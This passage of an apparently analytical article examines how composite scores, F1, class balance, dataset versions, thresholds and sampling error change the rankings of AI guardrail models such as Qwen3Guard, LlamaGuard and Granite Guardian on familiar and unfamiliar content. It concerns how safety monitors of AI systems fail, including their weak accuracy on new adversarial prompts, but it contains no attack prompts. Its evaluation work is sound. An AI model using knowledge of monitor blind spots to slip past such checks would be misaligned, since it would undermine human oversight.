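The table shows published F1 scores for the paper's own model and two others. AgentDoG-4B is the best of the nine dedicated guardrail models the researchers compared with their own. The column for a classifier that always answers "unsafe" is calculated from the class counts.

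| Test set | Items | Share unsafe | Constant "unsafe" | RePolicy-4B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentDoG-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 1,000 | 50.0% | 66.67 | 99.40 | 95.46 | 87.93 |
| R-Judge | 1,242 | 56.5% | 72.22 | 82.17 | 86.26 | 80.24 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 289 | 65.4% | 79.08 | 62.79 | 51.97 | 48.99 |
| ASSEBench | 1,476 | 54.6% | 70.64 | 88.11 | 81.10 | 82.85 |
| HINTBench | 709 | 82.2% | 90.25 | 97.23 | 96.47 | 90.25 |
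| AgentHazard | 2,653 | 100% | 100.00 | 99.20 | 93.73 | 87.87 |
| Plain mean | | | 79.81 | 88.15 | 84.17 | 79.69 |

The constant classifier, which flags every transcript, has a higher overall score than 16 of the 19 outside models, including AgentDoG-4B. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and RePolicy-4B itself score higher. On OpenAgentSafety, the constant classifier beats all 20 systems. AgentDoG-4B's F1 on HINTBench is identical to the constant classifier's, so that score doesn't rule out that AgentDoG-4B flagged every transcript there. A classifier that flags everything can get a high F1 when most items are unsafe, as they are in five of the six test sets, and averaging the six F1 scores doesn't correct for this.

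AgentHazard adds to the problem because it has no safe items and so, as *RePolicy* acknowledges, can't measure false alarms. Without it, RePolicy-4B's average drops to 85.9, still well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both average about 82.3. Leaving it out also moves GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, by less than a tenth of a point.

The alternative is to pool the items. The evaluator adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all the sets and calculates one F1 from the totals:

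pooled F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN).

An F1 score computed on the pooled items from several sets equals a weighted average of the sets' separate F1 scores. Each set's weight is the number of items the model flagged in it plus the number of unsafe items it contains, since 2TP + FP + FN = (TP + FP) + (TP + FN). The weights therefore differ between models, and a set counts more toward a model's score when the model flags more items in it.

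Weighting each published F1 by the number of unsafe items gives a rough estimate of the pooled score. This raises AgentHazard's weight from 17% to 49% and lowers OpenAgentSafety's from 17% to 3%. RePolicy-4B still leads with 93.9, but AgentDoG-4B (85.0) moves ahead of GLM-5.1 (81.5). In the published ranking, GLM-5.1 leads AgentDoG-4B by 81.06 to 79.69. Pooling would be a poor choice here because about half of the score would come from the one set that can't measure over-blocking.

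Pooling makes more sense when the combined data resemble the traffic the product will receive. Test sets rarely do, because their sizes mostly reflect how easy the data were to collect. In a composite of U and O, pooling would give more weight to whichever has the larger test set.

#### Equal weights with unequal effects

Artificial Analysis also gives equal weight to each dataset. Its headline score is the average of the F1 scores on WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). ToxicChat makes up 70% of the prompts but a third of the score. One XSTest prompt therefore has, very roughly, the influence of eleven ToxicChat prompts.

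Even with equal weights on the F1 scores, the same mistake can lower the headline score more on one dataset than on another. If a guardrail model with 80% recall goes from a 5% to a 10% false-positive rate on both ToxicChat and XSTest, its F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.51 on ToxicChat but only from 0.86 to 0.83 on XSTest, which has a much higher share of unsafe prompts. The drop is about five times as large on ToxicChat, even though XSTest is the dataset designed to detect over-blocking.

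Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by publishing average recall and specificity separately and plotting them against each other. It says F1 doesn't show where the errors come from, and advises buyers with high-stakes products to look at recall on the harms in their own field before the overall F1. NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, which included several NVIDIA models, but Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

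None of the three datasets in the average is designated as out-of-distribution. A model that scores well on all three can handle some variety in content, but any of the datasets could resemble its training data.

### When a language column measures unfamiliar content

An ordinary average can include out-of-distribution content for some models and not for others, as in GuardBench, a benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its 40 datasets cover English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places soon after the leaderboard opened. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

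IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English data, so its English results are closer to U and its results in the other four languages are closer to O. For a guardrail model trained on all five languages, every column may be in-distribution, in which case the average doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar languages.

Even Granite Guardian, whose safety training was in English, was built on a language model that already knew the other languages. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project at IBM, attributes the results to the strength of that multilingual model. Good results in German or Spanish are therefore weak evidence about languages that the underlying model barely knows.

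The GuardBench average covers six F1 scores, two for English (prompts and responses) and one for prompts in each of the other languages. This gives two-thirds of the weight to languages other than English. Suppose two guardrail models trained only in English have these results:

| | F1 in English | F1 in each other language | Average of six | Equal weight on English and the rest | Three-quarters weight on English |
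|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard F | 86 | 68 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| Guard G | 80 | 77 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 79.3 |

Guard G leads until the weight on English passes 60%, so a company whose users mostly write in English would choose F, although G is four points ahead on the leaderboard. Other languages get two-thirds of the weight because they fill two-thirds of the columns, and adding Portuguese and Dutch would raise that share to three-quarters.

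*RePolicy*'s average also measures different things for different models. *RePolicy* trains RePolicy-4B on synthetic agent transcripts and uses the six test sets only for evaluation, so the tests are new data for that model but in a format it was trained on. WildGuard is a moderation model for ordinary conversations, so the agent transcript format is new to it as well, and its overall score is only 37.30. The average is closer to a pure O for WildGuard than for RePolicy-4B, and it doesn't include U for either model.

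### When two scores can share a ranking

Mozilla.ai has a strict rule for comparing guardrail scores. Its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation for a software library called any-guardrail, says that two scores are comparable only if they share five things:

- the dataset revision, meaning the exact version of the test data
- the label mapping, which converts each model's output into the labels used for scoring
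- the metric
- the threshold policy, such as a fixed threshold of 0.5 or the threshold that gives the highest F1
- the harness, meaning the software that runs the test.

Mozilla.ai's software groups scores by these properties and never places scores from different groups in one ranked column.

A model's F1 can depend on which version of a dataset is used. The version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues audited has 571 records, while the one in *RePolicy* has 1,242. A classifier that labels every record unsafe has an F1 of 0.690 on the first version and 0.722 on the second, so a model's score could rise three points between versions without any improvement in the model. The difference is larger for HINTBench, where the same classifier scores 0.855 on the original version and 0.902 on the one in *RePolicy*.

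Even scores in the same table can come from tests run in different ways. *RePolicy* reports an F1 of 28.23 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 41.06 for the 8-billion-parameter version. It gave the smaller model each transcript as a user's request followed by an assistant's response, but gave the larger one the whole transcript as a single user message. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect input format as much as model size.

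*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a compact guardrail model, likewise states that values from its two test harnesses aren't interchangeable, even when they use the same rows of data. It also reports three kinds of F1. On one robustness test, the model has a "harm-F1" of 0.852, which treats "unsafe" as the positive class, and a "macro-F1" of 0.866, which averages the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes. The third, "combined-F1", applies the harm-F1 formula to pooled sets of safe and harmful items. A leaderboard that copied "F1" from several papers could easily mix all three.

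If a composite score averages a metric where higher is better with one where lower is better, more errors can raise the score. Mozilla.ai's page on WildGuard, *wild guard*, lists an F1 of 0.861 on Aegis and a false-positive rate of 0.789 on OR-Bench, which means the model flagged 79% of the safe prompts in that test. Averaging the two figures directly gives 0.825. Converting the false-positive rate to a specificity of 0.211 first lowers the average to 0.536.

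A composite combines different datasets, and often different metrics, so its parts can't all meet Mozilla.ai's conditions with one another. A workable version of the rule applies the conditions to each part separately, across all the models in the ranking. Every model's U should come from the same test under the same conditions, and so should every model's O.

Mozilla.ai shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero. In a composite, counting a missing score as zero would reduce the model's geometric or harmonic mean to zero, even though nobody had tested the model on that part. Leaving the part out of the calculation could help a model that would have failed it. The only fair options are to run the missing test or to leave the model out of the composite ranking.

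Mozilla.ai also flags a model's result on a dataset as contaminated if the model trained on that dataset. This flag could help sort datasets into U and O, since a flagged dataset doesn't belong in O. But an unflagged dataset may still closely resemble the training data.

Sorting datasets separately for each model would also break the comparability rule. If one model trained on ToxicChat and another on Aegis, the first model's O could include Aegis but not ToxicChat, and the second model's the reverse, so the two scores would come from different tests. An evaluator can avoid this by using only datasets unfamiliar to every model in the ranking, but fewer datasets qualify as more models join. The narrowly trained models in MOOD don't have this problem, but they aren't the commercial models most buyers choose between.

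## How the ranking of guardrail models changes with the metric

Rescoring the same models on the same prompts shows most clearly how a metric changes their ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides suitable data. Young tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published datasets and 145 new. The published prompts count as familiar because developers could have trained on them, though Young could not confirm which developers had. Young reports accuracy over safe and unsafe prompts together, not accuracy on unsafe prompts alone.

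### Nine models and seven rankings

Young gives separate accuracies on familiar and new prompts for nine of the ten models. The table shows their scores in percent, with ranks in brackets. The ranks, the three composites of familiar and new accuracy, and the last row are calculated from Young's figures.

| Model | Overall | Familiar | New | Gap | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
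| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 (1) | 91.0 (1) | 33.8 (5) | 57.2 (9) | 62.4 (3) | 49.3 (5) | 33.8 (5) |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 (2) | 87.1 (2) | 41.5 (4) | 45.6 (8) | 64.3 (2) | 56.2 (2) | 41.5 (4) |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 (3) | 84.8 (3) | 46.9 (3) | 37.9 (5) | 65.9 (1) | 60.4 (1) | 46.9 (3) |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4 (4) | 66.2 (4) | 27.6 (7) | 38.6 (6) | 46.9 (6) | 39.0 (7) | 27.6 (7) |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7 (5) | 64.8 (5) | 24.1 (9) | 40.6 (7) | 44.5 (7) | 35.1 (8) | 24.1 (9) |
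| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 (6) | 60.9 (6) | 51.0 (1) | 9.9 (2) | 56.0 (4) | 55.5 (3) | 51.0 (1) |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 (7) | 56.2 (8) | 49.7 (2) | 6.5 (1) | 53.0 (5) | 52.8 (4) | 49.7 (2) |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7 (8) | 57.5 (7) | 29.7 (6) | 27.8 (4) | 43.6 (8) | 39.2 (6) | 29.7 (6) |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 (9) | 51.1 (9) | 24.8 (8) | 26.2 (3) | 38.0 (9) | 33.4 (9) | 24.8 (8) |
| Constant "unsafe" | 64.7 | 61.5 | 93.1 | −31.6 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 |

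(WildGuard's two component figures imply an overall accuracy of 82.5%, not 82.8%, but the discrepancy is too small to change any rank.)

Qwen3Guard-8B ranks first, third, fifth or last, depending on the metric. Its accuracy falls from 91.0% on familiar prompts to 33.8% on new ones, but its overall accuracy is still 85.3% because new prompts make up only a tenth of the test. Overall accuracy is therefore itself a composite of the two, with nine-tenths of the weight on familiar prompts.

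Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B ranks first by both means, though it leads on neither component. It has the highest arithmetic mean when the weight on familiar prompts is between about 0.15 and 0.68. Above that range Qwen3Guard-8B ranks first, and below it LlamaGuard-3-1B does.

LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B rank sixth and seventh overall but first and second on new prompts. Both label only about half of the new prompts correctly, so they rise mostly because the other models' accuracy falls. LlamaGuard-3-8B ranks last or next to last by every metric except the gap between accuracy on familiar and new prompts. It ranks third by that metric because it already mislabels about half of the familiar prompts, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

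All nine models are less accurate on new prompts than on familiar ones, so ranking them by the minimum of the two accuracies gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on new prompts. A buyer who used the minimum to compare these nine models would in effect be ignoring their accuracy on familiar prompts.

### Young's case for generalisation

Young concludes that the primary metric should be generalisation ability, not overall accuracy, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be the better choice for buyers who expect new kinds of attack. Young is right that overall accuracy hides something important about Qwen3Guard-8B. But the gap between accuracy on familiar and new prompts is a poor metric alone, because it ignores how accurate a model was to begin with. Another problem is that almost none of the new prompts are safe.

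Young counts 135 unsafe and 10 safe prompts in the new set, and about 800 unsafe and 500 safe prompts in the familiar set. A classifier that labels every prompt "unsafe" is therefore right on 93.1% of the new prompts. It beats all nine models on new-prompt accuracy, the gap between familiar and new accuracy, both means and the minimum. At least one model beats it on overall accuracy and on familiar-prompt accuracy.

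The difference in class balance can also create a gap where there is no loss of ability. Suppose a model has the same recall r and the same specificity s on both sets. Then:

- familiar accuracy = 0.615r + 0.385s
- new accuracy = 0.931r + 0.069s
- gap = 0.316 × (s − r)

A model that rarely flags anything has a high s and a low r, so its accuracy drops on the new set even if its behaviour doesn't change. Across the whole test, LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of safe prompts and caught 21.8% of unsafe ones. The formula gives it a gap of 23.8 points, compared with the 26.2 that Young reports, so most of its apparent failure to generalise could come from the mix of prompts.

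The same formula explains only 2.9 points of Qwen3Guard-8B's 57.2-point drop, so nearly all of the drop is real. The model labelled 49 new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were safe, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 unsafe ones, a recall of 29% to 36%. A similar calculation puts its recall on familiar unsafe prompts at about 90%.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught roughly half of the unsafe prompts in both sets. That is stable, but it also got 34% of safe prompts wrong, which leaves it with a balanced accuracy of 57.8% over the whole test. Qwen3Guard-8B has 86.6%. (Young's error analysis says that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through only 12.5% of unsafe prompts. This would fit with a recall of about half if many of its outputs were not readable verdicts and counted as errors, in which case part of its low score is a formatting problem.)

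#### Contamination or difficulty

Young suggests that the drop on new prompts may be due to contamination from training on the published prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in kind from the published ones, so a model could do badly on them even if it had never seen the published prompts.

Some evidence suggests that the new set is harder. All nine models did worse on it, and Young notes that the study's choice of prompts may have favoured attacks expected to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable, although the annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89). Published examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's plea for a late refund, and the category counts imply that both kinds of prompt are labelled unsafe. A guardrail model that allows such prompts may just be using a narrower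 definition of harm.

Qwen3Guard-8B went from 30 points ahead of LlamaGuard-3-1B to 17 points behind, which a uniformly harder test should not cause. Contamination could explain the reversal, but so could training on a narrow style of prompt. An evaluator could distinguish between these by writing new prompts that match the published ones in topic, style and share of safe items. If Qwen3Guard-8B still scored 91% on those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

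Accuracy on new content therefore belongs in the score, but Young's new set can't support a ranking based mainly on that accuracy. A better set would have about as many safe prompts as unsafe ones. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) built such a test from about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks and used it to evaluate general-purpose models as moderators. Of the five models in the main ranking, Llama-3.1-8B had the second-highest recall, 92.3%, behind Gemma-2-9B's 92.5%. But Llama also flagged 85% of harmless items and had the lowest macro-F1 of the five.

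### Specialists on three unfamiliar formats

Even a balanced test of new content may cover only one kind of unfamiliarity. Pham and colleagues tested several specialised models on three formats that were new to their model, UniGuard-0.6B. ATBench contains agent transcripts, PolicyGuardBench pairs web agents' transcripts with written policies, and DynaBench requires the model to judge whether an interaction complies with a policy that changes from item to item. The table gives F1, with "unsafe" or "violation" as the positive class. The means and the last row are calculated from published figures.

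| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.52 | 81.79 | 76.90 | 75.1 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.89 | 62.96 | 75.32 | 66.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 | 65.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 | 65.1 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 8.28 | 8.02 | 70.41 | 28.9 |
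| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 | 23.6 |
| Constant "unsafe" | 66.40 | 59.5 | 65.93 | 64.0 |

PolicyGuard-4B has the highest score on PolicyGuardBench and the lowest on ATBench. It is excellent on one format and nearly useless on another, but a model that is mediocre on every format could have the same mean of 55.5. AgentDoG-4B and DynaGuard-4B have almost the same mean, but AgentDoG-4B is 11 points ahead on ATBench and 10 points behind on DynaBench. A company choosing between them for a particular product should compare their scores on the format it uses.

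Using the minimum instead of the mean exposes PolicyGuard-4B's failure on ATBench. It also ranks the constant classifier (59.5) slightly above DynaGuard-4B (59.25), so it doesn't fix the weakness of F1.

How unfamiliar these formats are depends on the model. PolicyGuard-4B was trained on PolicyGuardBench's own training data (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*), so its 87.59 is closer to a score on familiar content, which O is supposed to exclude. On the two other formats, PolicyGuard-4B averages 39.5. AgentDoG-4B averages 63.3 on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, barely above the constant classifier's 62.7.

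Wen and colleagues also ran their own out-of-distribution test, training the model on four of five kinds of website and testing it on the fifth. The average F1 was 90.9 on the kind left out, compared with 93.2 on the kinds used in training. By this test the method generalises very well, but by ATBench the resulting model hardly generalises at all. A leaderboard could fairly report either result as "OOD accuracy".

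#### F1 scores that a constant classifier can match

UniGuard-0.6B and the constant classifier have the same F1 on ATBench to two decimal places. Pham and colleagues don't report the precision or recall that would show whether UniGuard-0.6B flags every transcript. But they report that its F1 rises to 74.95 on the 73% of transcripts where it is most confident, so at least its confidence scores carry some information.

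*ATBench* reports a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 59.2% for AgentDoG-4B. The test has 497 unsafe and 503 safe transcripts, so the model flagged about 60% of the safe ones. Among the general-purpose models in the same test, GPT-5.4 has a higher F1 than Gemini 3 Flash (76.7 vs. 74.9) but a lower accuracy (73.7% vs. 76.4%). GPT-5.4 catches more unsafe transcripts but also flags about twice as many safe ones.

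In an extreme case, Wen and colleagues found that the Llama Guard models often gave nearly every item in PolicyGuardBench the same label. Llama Guard 2 has an accuracy of 57.5% and an F1 of 0.2, which is what a model gets by labelling almost everything safe. Llama Guard 3 has an accuracy of 42.5% and an F1 of 59.5, which is what a model gets by labelling almost everything unsafe. Llama Guard 2 therefore ranks higher on accuracy but lower on F1, although neither model is distinguishing safe items from unsafe ones.

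The ranking can also change depending on whether the models check users' prompts or responses. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often verdicts changed when retrieved documents were added to the input. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss was the second most robust model at checking prompts and the least robust at checking responses. An average over the two tasks would hide this difference, as would an average over formats.

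### When a change of rank is noise

A change of rank may also come from the luck of which prompts are in the test. If a model labels a share p of n prompts correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For Qwen3Guard-8B on Young's 145 new prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145) = 7.7 points, so its accuracy on similar prompts could plausibly be from 26% to 42%. On the 1,300 familiar prompts, the margin is only 1.6 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's gap of 6.5 points has a margin of 8.6 points, so there may be no gap. Its lead over LlamaGuard-3-1B as the best generaliser is well within sampling error.

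#### Comparing two models

When two models have answered the same prompts, checking whether their intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between them. Young's overall intervals for Qwen3Guard-8B (83.4% to 87.1%) and WildGuard-7B (80.8% to 84.8%) overlap, but Young found a statistically significant difference using McNemar's test, which compares the models prompt by prompt.

McNemar's test counts only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose there are D of these. If the models are equally good, each of these prompts is like a coin toss, and one model will typically lead the other by about √D prompts. A lead of more than 1.96 × √D prompts is therefore unlikely to be luck.

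On the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B labelled 74 correctly and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B labelled 72. That lead of two isn't significant for any value of D, the number of prompts that only one of the two models being compared labelled correctly. LlamaGuard-3-1B's lead of 25 over Qwen3Guard-8B is significant for any D, since a lead of 24 would be enough even if D were 145. Its lead of about 14 over WildGuard-7B is significant only if D is at most 51. Young doesn't publish D for the new prompts, but it would be about 73 for this last pair if the two models' errors were unrelated.

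#### From tests to possible ranks

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) turns such comparisons into a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse than it.

Applying this to Young's new prompts, again assuming unrelated errors, gives these ranges:

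| Models | Possible rank on new prompts |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-1B, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 1 to 4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 1 to 5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 4 to 9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, ShieldGemma-2B, LlamaGuard-3-8B, Nemotron-Safety-8B | 5 to 9 |

The new prompts can separate a stronger group of models from a weaker one, but they can't rank the models within either group. Qwen3Guard-8B's fall from first place is the best-supported change in the ranking, but even this is less certain given the number of comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, so one or two pairs would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if all nine models were equally good. After a simple correction for this, still assuming unrelated errors, Qwen3Guard-8B would no longer be significantly worse than any other model.

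These ranges are probably also too narrow because they treat the 145 prompts as independent. Two categories supply 75 of the prompts, and a model that misses one prompt in a category is likely to miss others. In a test of 15 language models on 57 subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini found that each model had a clearly defined rank when they treated every answer as independent, but that several models' ranges overlapped when they treated each subject as a single observation. They also recommend setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and ignoring smaller leads even if they are statistically significant.

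The choice of composite also affects the uncertainty of the score. The 7.7-point margin of error on Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy on new prompts adds about 3.9 points of uncertainty to its arithmetic mean but 8.2 to its harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to the lower score. Because models usually score lower on new prompts, an evaluator who uses a harmonic mean or a minimum needs more of them for the same precision. Even by the arithmetic mean, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B leads Qwen3Guard-8B by only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.7 points if their errors are unrelated.

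A small test can rank models reliably if their scores are far enough apart. Hu found that about 100 items per benchmark produced almost the same macro-F1 ranking as the full set. But the five models' scores ranged from 0.443 to 0.824, and scores on most leaderboards are closer together.

#### Changes that more prompts would not remove

A model's rank can change with the wording of its instructions as well as with sampling error. Young also tested five of the models with seven versions of the instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's overall accuracy varied by 1.0 point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, which was enough to move it between third and last of the five. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a language model judges the safety of six chatbots. Across 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, the safest and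 least safe chatbots kept their places, and most of the reversals were among those ranked in the middle.

The largest discrepancy is between two scores for Qwen3Guard-4B on DynaBench. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 70.41, ahead of AgentDoG-4B. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report 3.66, the lowest of 13 systems, because the model flagged only about six of the 543 items. They supplied the policy as context but kept the model's own fixed list of harms, so it may have been judging general safety instead of compliance with the policy. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a 67-point difference in F1, since the margin of error on accuracy with 543 items is about 4 points. A larger test set would only give a more precise score on each team's version of the task.

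## Choosing a training recipe or threshold by a composite score

Developers face the same problem as buyers when they choose between versions of their own guardrail model. The versions may come from different training recipes, or from one trained model with different thresholds. If developers choose by a composite score, its formula affects which version users get.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports enough component scores to show how much the composite formula matters. Baszta is a 124-million-parameter Polish guardrail model from the company Billennium. It gives each text a separate yes/no label for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and a text with five no's counts as safe. The team trained it on 26,248 texts, mostly from existing Polish datasets, and held back 4,522 texts of the same kind, 1,741 of them safe, for the in-distribution test.

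The OOD test is Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts, all harmful. Most are commands to a chatbot, such as "Write how…", while most of the training texts are statements. The crime category applies to 505 prompts (97%), hate to 43, self-harm to 31, sexual content to 18 and vulgarity to 4.

The main measure is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The four vulgar prompts therefore count as much as the 505 about crime. Micro F1 pools all the label decisions, so crime dominates it. Both differ from unsafe accuracy because a model loses points for flagging a harmful prompt under the wrong category.

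### A lead that depended on tuning

Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with Bielik Guard, another small Polish guardrail model. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (*Bielik Guard*, 2026) trained it on 6,885 texts labelled by more than 1,500 volunteers and gave priority to avoiding false alarms. Bielik Guard's false-positive rate was 0.63% on 3,000 prompts from real users.

At first Baszta seemed well ahead on Gadzi Język. But its developers had tuned its thresholds on part of that set, while Bielik Guard was still using its default threshold of 0.5. They then tuned both models on the same 187 prompts and tested them on the other 333:

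| | Baszta | Bielik Guard | Always "crime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, only Baszta tuned | 0.699 | 0.619 | |
| Macro F1, both tuned | 0.712 | 0.782 | 0.197 |
| Micro F1, only Baszta tuned | 0.927 | 0.582 | |
| Micro F1, both tuned | 0.929 | 0.903 | 0.910 |

(Baszta's scores differ slightly between rows because the test prompts do. Wróbel and colleagues report a higher F1 for the untuned Bielik Guard on this set, 0.712, so its default score may depend on the version or the set-up.)

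Baszta's 8-point lead in macro F1 became a 7-point deficit, with a 95% confidence interval from 26 points behind to 5 points ahead. Its lead in micro F1 shrank from 34 points to 2.6. The 2.6-point lead is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.011), but the team tested five configurations against Bielik Guard, and a simple correction for this raises the p-value to 0.055.

The micro F1 scores mean little, as the last column shows. The 333 test prompts have 375 labels, 322 of them for crime. A classifier that labels every prompt "crime" and nothing else has 322 true positives, 11 false positives and 53 false negatives, so its micro F1 is 644 / 708 = 0.910. That is higher than Bielik Guard's and only 2 points below Baszta's. Its macro F1 is 0.197, because its F1 is 0.983 for crime and zero for every other category.

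Baszta's F1 for crime after tuning is also 0.983. On this evidence alone, its crime label could be a constant too.

### Three recipes in opposite orders

Górski and colleagues also trained two variants of Baszta, changing one thing each time. One gives more weight to rare categories during training. The other, called mean pooling, bases its decision on an average over all the tokens in the text, where the original uses a single summary token. The table shows their macro F1 scores and two composites calculated from them:

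| Recipe | In-distribution | OOD | Plain average | Average after rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9111 | 0.699 | 0.805 | 0.500 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 | 0.785 | 0.732 |
| Mean pooling | 0.9138 | 0.606 | 0.760 | 0.500 |

The recipes' in-distribution ranking is the exact reverse of their OOD ranking. A developer who looked only at in-distribution scores would choose mean pooling, which beats the next recipe by 0.0002 on that measure but has the lowest OOD score.

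The original recipe scores highest on the plain average, and it stays highest until the weight on the in-distribution score reaches 94.5%. The rare-category recipe scores highest from there to 99.6%, and mean pooling scores highest above that.

Rescaling changes the result. In each column, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

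The rare-category recipe then has the highest average, with 0.926 for in-distribution performance and 0.538 for OOD performance. The original and mean pooling both average 0.5 because each is best on one measure and worst on the other.

Both composites nominally give the two columns equal weight, but they imply very different trade-offs. In the plain average, one point of in-distribution F1 counts as much as one point of OOD F1. After rescaling, the whole in-distribution range of 0.27 points counts as much as the whole OOD range of 9.3 points, so one in-distribution point counts as much as 34 OOD points. This is equivalent to a weighted average of the raw scores with 97.2% of the weight on the in-distribution score, which few developers would choose deliberately.

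### Effective weight

The plain average has a hidden weighting of its own. The recipes hardly differ in-distribution, so the OOD column decides the ranking almost alone. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, distinguish a part's nominal weight, the one stated in the formula, from its actual influence on the composite. One measure of that influence, which they take from research on psychological testing, is the effective weight:

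effective weight of part i = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y),

where xᵢ is the part's score, wᵢ is its nominal weight and y is the composite. The effective weights add up to 100% and show how much of the composite's variation between candidates comes from each part. For the plain average of the three recipes, they are 103% for the OOD score and −3% for the in-distribution score. The second is negative because the recipes with better in-distribution scores have worse composites.

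After rescaling, the same formula gives the in-distribution score an effective weight of 92% and the OOD score 8%. The two columns mostly cancel out, leaving the rare-category recipe's near-top in-distribution score. Effective weights based on three candidates are therefore fragile, but they show that neither composite is effectively weighted 50/50.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the overall score and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the other two, which must be a slip, since the shares of unrelated parts add up to 100%.)

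A common remedy is to standardise each part by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Averaging the standardised parts again ranks the rare-category recipe first of the three, at 0.34, followed by the original at −0.11 and mean pooling at −0.23.

Standardising gives two equally weighted parts the same influence on the total, but three parts may still differ in influence. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, explain that a part that correlates with the other parts contributes more to the total. Suppose a guardrail composite combines recall on familiar harm, recall on unfamiliar harm, and specificity, which accounts for false alarms. Across models, the two recalls have a correlation of 0.7, and specificity is uncorrelated with both. If the evaluator standardises all three and adds them up, the total has a squared correlation of 0.66 with each recall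 but only 0.23 with specificity.

Beauducel and Kock solve this by using the correlations to adjust the weights. In this example, specificity would get 46% of the weight and each recall 27%. This makes sense if each part should influence the ranking equally. But a developer usually wants the weights to reflect how much harm each kind of error does, which doesn't depend on how much the candidates differ.

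#### When a new candidate changes the winner

Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores has another flaw, which is that adding a poor candidate can change which of the others wins. Górski and colleagues also tested a simple classifier based on counts of words and character sequences. It has a macro F1 of 0.868 in-distribution and 0.462 on Gadzi Język, lower than all three recipes on both. (They set its thresholds differently, so the comparison is rough.) Adding it to the table stretches the in-distribution range from 0.27 points to 4.6, so the small differences between the recipes count for much less. The rescaled averages become:

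- Original: 0.971
- More weight on rare categories: 0.907
- Mean pooling: 0.804
- Word-counting classifier: 0

The original recipe now wins, although nothing about the three recipes has changed.

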